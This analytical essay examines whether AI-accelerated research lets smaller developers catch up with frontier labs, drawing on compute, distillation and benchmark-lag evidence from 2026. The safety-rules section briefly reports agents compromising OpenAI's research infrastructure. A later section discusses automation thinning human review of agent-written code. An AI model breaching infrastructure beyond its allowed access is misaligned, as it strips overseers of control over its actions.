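Readers can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

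If McCandlish is right about the roadmap, some of Anthropic's advantage comes from methods that rivals could copy if they knew them. A description of those methods would not help rivals much if the speed-up depended only on having more chips.

METR does not take payment for its evaluations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that it relies on donations, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. METR publicly criticized Anthropic in May, which is some evidence that this support has not made it reluctant to criticize AI companies. The lack of data from other companies is a bigger problem. Naam complains that even Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI about how its agents perform in daily work, and no comparable measurement exists for a developer short of compute. It is therefore unknown whether agents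 have sped up smaller developers by more or less than twofold.

### First use of the best agents

A laboratory can use a new model in its own research before selling it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month head start gives a laboratory agents that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the agents its rivals can rent are able to handle.

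Public release limits this advantage. Once Anthropic sells a model, a start-up can use it to write training code as Anthropic does. If the start-up's research then speeds up by as much as Anthropic's did, Anthropic's lead, measured in months, stays roughly constant. The lead grows if each generation of agents speeds up research more than the last, because the start-up is always working at the previous generation's pace.

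The evidence is mixed on whether automation is widening or narrowing the set of actors who can train frontier models. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. The gap on LM Arena points the other way, because it kept narrowing until at least September 2026, after Anthropic had been accelerating for most of a year. But votes on released models can't reveal a lead that a company keeps private. Releasing a model also helps outsiders less when the company restricts how they can use it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for AI research.

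### Bigger budgets and cheaper tokens

Falling prices are the best answer to the $60 million bill. IT Masters Mag reports that an index of what customers pay for language models fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. After its price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1.20 per million tokens of output and less for input. If a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, Luna could do it for at most 60 cents. The university researcher with $40 a day could then buy more than 60 days of work, if Luna is good enough to do it.

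Cheaper tokens may be enough for a developer aiming at a fixed capability level. They help much less if the developer is trying to keep up with OpenAI, where the median researcher's token bill quadrupled between mid-August and October. Lower prices led OpenAI's researchers to use more tokens, probably from better models.

### Secrets and the people who know them

Leading laboratories now withhold a lot of information, as Anthropic did when it cut parts of METR's report. Secrecy matters more when agents speed up research, because a laboratory can find more improvements before its rivals learn of the first.

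But employees take secrets with them when they leave. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to a start-up knows which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed. Secrets should still spread well this way, since people at OpenAI came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

Automation could reduce how much know-how spreads when employees change companies. If agents make more of the discoveries, fewer employees will understand each one. Employees who leave also can't take the internal models, the tools built around them or the compute to run them. Someone used to running $23,000 of agents a day may get much less done at a company that can afford only $40 a day.

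### When safety rules slow the leaders

Safety rules that restrict the most capable models first could give other developers time to catch up. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

OpenAI then restricted work on its Astra model further on 7 August, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs, so total use fell by only about 2% even though the restriction delayed Astra.

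Two weeks is also short compared with the roughly 18 months that a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. METR finished its work at Anthropic more than six weeks after Amodei's appeal and still found the company moving at twice its old pace.

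Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It worries that a slowdown without verification would let the least cautious developers catch up. That would widen the set of frontier developers, but not in the way that advocates of wider access intend.

### Fewer people in control

Automation may also change how many people inside a laboratory have a say in what it trains. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. This could widen access, since a start-up with enough chips would no longer need a thousand skilled employees. But a laboratory that already has thousands could manage with hundreds, and its leaders would depend on far fewer people.

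Employees can refuse to do something, resign over it or tell outsiders. Suppose each person who knows about a serious abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that someone reports it is about 10% if ten people know, 63% if 100 know, and almost 100% if 1,000 know. Real people influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little, but secrets are generally easier to keep in a small group. AI agents might refuse or report an abuse too, but the company trains them and decides what they can see.

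Staff can also put pressure on a company by threatening to leave. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees did so after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. The staff were supporting the chief executive in that case, but their threat worked because OpenAI could not carry on without them. A company with good enough agents might be able to carry on without its staff.

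Laboratories show little sign of shrinking so far. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents, but this was only a survey answer. Documented work on safety and alignment at the company grew by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires. The clearest pressure is on human oversight of code. Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, and an automated reviewer already checks each proposed change. If human review is the bottleneck, Anthropic will be tempted to do less of it.

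Outside oversight could replace some of these internal checks. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and publish how much AI is speeding up their research, and Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. How much this would help depends on the terms. At Anthropic, METR could tell the public whether a conclusion relied on deleted evidence, but not what that evidence was.

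## Case studies of developers short of compute or of expertise

Several Chinese companies have built strong models with a tenth or less of the leaders' compute. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had some of the world's largest clusters but for years trained weaker models than OpenAI or Anthropic. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effects of limited compute and limited expertise.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are also short of compute by the leaders' standards. These four Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, so it is hard to separate the prospects of Chinese developers from those of open-weight developers.

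### Inventing, copying and distilling

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how a developer might make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. The developer could invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on their models' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

DeepSeek is the best-known inventor among the compute-poor. One of its inventions, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), made it cheaper to train a model by trial and error. An older method trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how good an answer will be. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares the answers with each other:

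advantage = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with no second network to train or keep in memory.

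A shortage of chips may encourage such inventions, because a developer with small training runs loses far less than OpenAI would if an unproven design fails. But Epoch AI expects compute-rich developers to find new methods at least as fast, since they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. It notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those ideas may have needed little compute to discover, like Muon, which came out of a contest on eight GPUs.

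Copying existing models has a better record. Several developers imitated OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. Epoch AI estimates that one imitator, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the details of its training. The team's program used roughly half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

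A developer that copies a rival's method still lags behind the rival. If it understood the method on the day of release but took three months to train its own model, the rival would have three more months of progress by the time the copy was ready. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. According to its accounts, Z.ai spent about $8 on R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. Rich developers also copy their rivals, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

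Epoch AI cites one estimate of how much companies gain from each other's research, in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raises a company's own market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute, but the estimate gives no reason to think that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Research agents could make copying easier, though the ones that tried to rebuild SDPO did not fully succeed.

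### What distillation can transfer

Distillation originally meant training a weaker model (the student) on the probabilities that a stronger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 30%, the student learns that "dog" would also have been reasonable. An outsider who pays to use Claude usually sees only the finished text, which in this example would contain only "cat". Training on such text transfers less information per token, but it works, and most people now call it distillation too.

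DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, about 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on them. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
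| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of its teacher's skill on MATH but loses more than half of it on the other two tests. A developer who reported only the MATH result could therefore make the loss from distillation look small. In Epoch AI's comparison, distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

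Savings across a broad range of abilities are smaller and harder to measure. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it could have contributed at most a sixfold saving. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

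Data for distillation is cheap. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, so 4 billion tokens would cost about $14,000. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, or 100 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000. Epoch AI finds it plausible that this much text could noticeably improve a model. But a model also needs large-scale trial and error to learn to reason across many kinds of task, and the developer has to set that up and pay for it itself.

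Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that inventing and copying probably don't close the rest. It admits the evidence is thin and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change the result.

In the example from *Meek Models*, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap amounts to a delay of roughly ten months. If distillation saves a factor of four, the gap falls to 2.5-fold and the delay to roughly four months.

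### How far behind they are

Measured delays are close to this range. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models between January and May 2026. The figure had been three months in October 2025.

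The answer depends a lot on the tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. On its own set, which it had fixed in advance and which included private tests, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. These are some of the scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
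|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs into other languages, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is small on familiar public tests, where scores are already near the maximum, and large on the rest. CAISI combined the results into ratings of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

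Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to erase America's lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web-page coding when it came out in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It ranked third worldwide on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

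The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measures the gap in two ways. The first is how long ago the leaders had a model as good as K3. This was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index, using a preliminary score for K3, and only about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. The second is how long K3's makers will need to match today's leader. On current trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release, though the forecast ranges from about six and a half months to twelve and a half. TheLLM forecast is longer than the backward-looking figure because Anthropic had just made an unusually large jump.

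Tests of hacking ability also give conflicting results. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. K3 compared less well with American models in a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

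The estimates from the autumn are furthest apart. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the calculation relied on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Both estimates can be true, because gaining a few points on a nearly saturated test can take the leaders anywhere from weeks to most of a year, so the lag in months can't be worked out from the percentage.

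The most reasonable estimate for 2026 is that companies with a tenth of the leading developers' compute are four to nine months behind them, which is a small gap given the difference in compute. Within a year of a capability level's first appearance, these companies can therefore reach it too, and everyone else can get access to it through open weights.

### Skill, speed or borrowed outputs

How much distillation helped the Chinese developers get this close is disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

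In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that distillation is not the major factor. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model much longer by trial and error, on more tasks and with more compute. The resulting model has about 750 billion parameters, a little over a quarter of K3's size, and competed with the best American models on coding. Outputs from Claude would not have given Z.ai the practice tasks or the systems to run them at scale, but Chinese laboratories can buy practice tasks from the American companies that also supply OpenAI and Anthropic.

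Lambert gives more weight to speed of release. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months. If they test for two months and Z.ai for a week, a five-month gap between public releases means a gap of nearly seven months between finished models. Part of the apparent catching-up would then come from the leaders' caution and would be weak evidence of Z.ai's efficiency.

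Events in November 2026 count somewhat against Lambert's view of distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. It missed the date partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Another source said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. If distillation hardly mattered, blocking it should not have delayed anyone. But the sources are anonymous, and "partly" leaves unclear how much the blocking contributed to Z.ai's delay. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, on the older 750-billion-parameter base.

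Rented chips also contributed to Moonshot's success. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reporting in The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to developing K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for overseas arrangements that give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 25% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about a year to complete a training run as large as the one for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, and 20 months to complete one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

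A company that is short of compute by OpenAI's standards, such as Moonshot, can still depend on having a great deal of it. Losing its chips would still matter to Moonshot, even with better tools.

### Survivors and reported costs

DeepSeek and Moonshot are famous because they succeeded. China has more than 1,100 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, but only three Chinese models were in LiveBench's top 15 after DeepSeek's September release. If 50 developers each had an independent 5% chance of getting within six months of the frontier, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. Its success would look like proof that small budgets are enough, even though the next developer to try would still have only a 5% chance.

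scaling01 acknowledges this problem in comparing trends, since Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories and may simply have made risky bets that paid off. A fair test would follow every developer that started with a similar budget, including those that gave up, and nobody has published one.

Reported costs also omit much of what developers spend. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek said at the time that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek spent the same proportion on R&D compute as Z.ai, the total would be about $45 million, excluding staff. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

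Estimates of training compute likewise leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. A model trained on Claude's outputs shows what a latecomer can do while someone else pays to develop frontier models, but not what the latecomer could do alone.

### Plenty of chips and a weaker model

xAI's record shows how far a large cluster can fall short of a leading model. The table uses estimates by Epoch AI (2026) of training compute and scores on its capabilities index. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

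| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Grok 4 was trained with more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. It also used about 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, and those two models' scores are too close to distinguish. DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other people's ideas, and possibly from the outputs of their models, so the 120-fold ratio exaggerates the difference in skill. The comparison with GPT-5 is fairer, and even if the estimates are off by a factor of two or three, xAI got much less capability from its compute than OpenAI did.

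Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) counts five companies able to spend billions on a leading model and judges that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were not succeeding despite their spending. It attributes Meta's problems to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. xAI had built two enormous data centres in record time but was losing key staff, and it was handing the first, Colossus 1, to Anthropic because xAI could not make use of it.

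That deal matters for access because, when expertise is scarce, a developer that can't use its chips well can earn more by renting them to one that can. Chips therefore move towards the laboratories that already lead. Good research agents could weaken this incentive by helping the owner make better use of its own chips.

Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model, but that judgement was soon out of date. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored 155.1 on the Epoch index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. By September both Meta and SpaceXAI had models ranked above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither company leads the field, but both are now closer to the front than the best Chinese developers. Moonshot is reportedly interested in distilling Meta's models, which suggests that it rates them highly.

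Meta's recovery followed a hiring spree in 2025. It had the chips and could buy much of the expertise it lacked, at prices that no university and few start-ups could pay. Developers that have expertise but lack chips find it harder to buy what they need. Moonshot, for example, reportedly had to scrap a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, a much wider gap than Epoch AI found for junior researchers. These laboratories have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier. A lack of skill has therefore limited entry mostly for organisations that could already afford the chips.

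Automating that skill would probably let rich firms and states train frontier models first. A government that owned 100,000 H100s could do a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 25% utilisation, three times the estimate for GPT-5, but it would lack a team that had managed such a run. An agent able to supply that experience would be worth billions to this government. A university with 100 H100s would still have too little compute for such a run, so it would use the same agent as a good research assistant.

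Even a rich developer may not find it so easy to make up for missing expertise with coding agents, for two reasons. First, if leadership was the problem at Meta, no coding agent would have fixed it. Second, the leading developers own the best agents. Google has more of its own chips than almost anyone, yet its engineers prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. A newcomer that relies on rented agents for expertise depends on a competitor to keep renting them out.

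### Tools meant for everyone else

Some products aim to give smaller developers expertise directly. AutoScientist, from the start-up Adaption, automates the fine-tuning of open-weight models. *Adaption AutoScientist*, a product listing by Austin, claims that the tool outperforms human AI researchers by 35% on average, across eight fields and datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples. The company ran this evaluation itself, and such a figure depends heavily on who the researchers were and how long they had.

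One user's test gave a more modest result. The user wanted a model that reads notes on software changes and recommends what to do about them. AutoScientist trained on 27,965 examples, expanded from 1,002 real ones, and ran five rounds of improvement. The best version beat the original model in 52.56% of comparisons, according to *Results (AutoScientist evaluation)*. A result that close to half could easily be luck if there were fewer than about 1,500 comparisons, and choosing the best of several versions makes luck more likely.

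Even if AutoScientist works as advertised, it doesn't create a base model. It adjusts open-weight models that others have trained and released, so it can't produce a model larger than the largest of those. It could let a small firm build a useful classifier without hiring a specialist, which would widen access by the easiest of the three standards.

Chip code is more relevant to large models. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips because programmers have spent years writing fast routines, known as kernels, for them. A developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips needs new kernels for every important operation. AI models are getting good at writing kernels. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were the two best models in July on KernelBench, a test of writing GPU kernels. Anyone with enough hardware can run K3. But a model that writes good GPU kernels may not write good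 Ascend kernels, because it has much less Ascend code to learn from.

At the end of September, DeepSeek announced it was working with Huawei on software tools for Ascend chips and released part of the code, as Inc. Russia (2026) reports. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation, which makes chips with less memory more useful.

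Huawei's chips can already train large models. Huawei reports training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total. Huawei's later Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion of them for each token.

Automated kernel writing may be the most valuable kind of ML tooling for a country cut off from Nvidia. Software can make Ascend chips usable, but the number of chips still limits what the country can train. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, but Reuters' source said the capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

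Another approach is to pool chips that many people already own and train over the internet, but communication between the machines is slow. In ordinary training, the machines exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at four bytes each, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes over five minutes to send on a connection of one gigabit per second, while the computation for each step might take seconds.

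Prime Intellect, the company that later ran the automated speedrun search, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024 by having each site take 100 steps independently before the sites exchanged updates. It also compressed each number sent from four bytes to one, and the two changes together cut traffic 400-fold. The sites' copies of the model diverge slightly between exchanges, which reduces efficiency somewhat, but the training still worked across three continents.

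Covenant-72B, from 2026, is among the largest models trained this way. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is one and a half times GPT-3's total and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need owners willing to lend about 4,600 H100s at 25% utilisation, and probably more to make up for slow connections.
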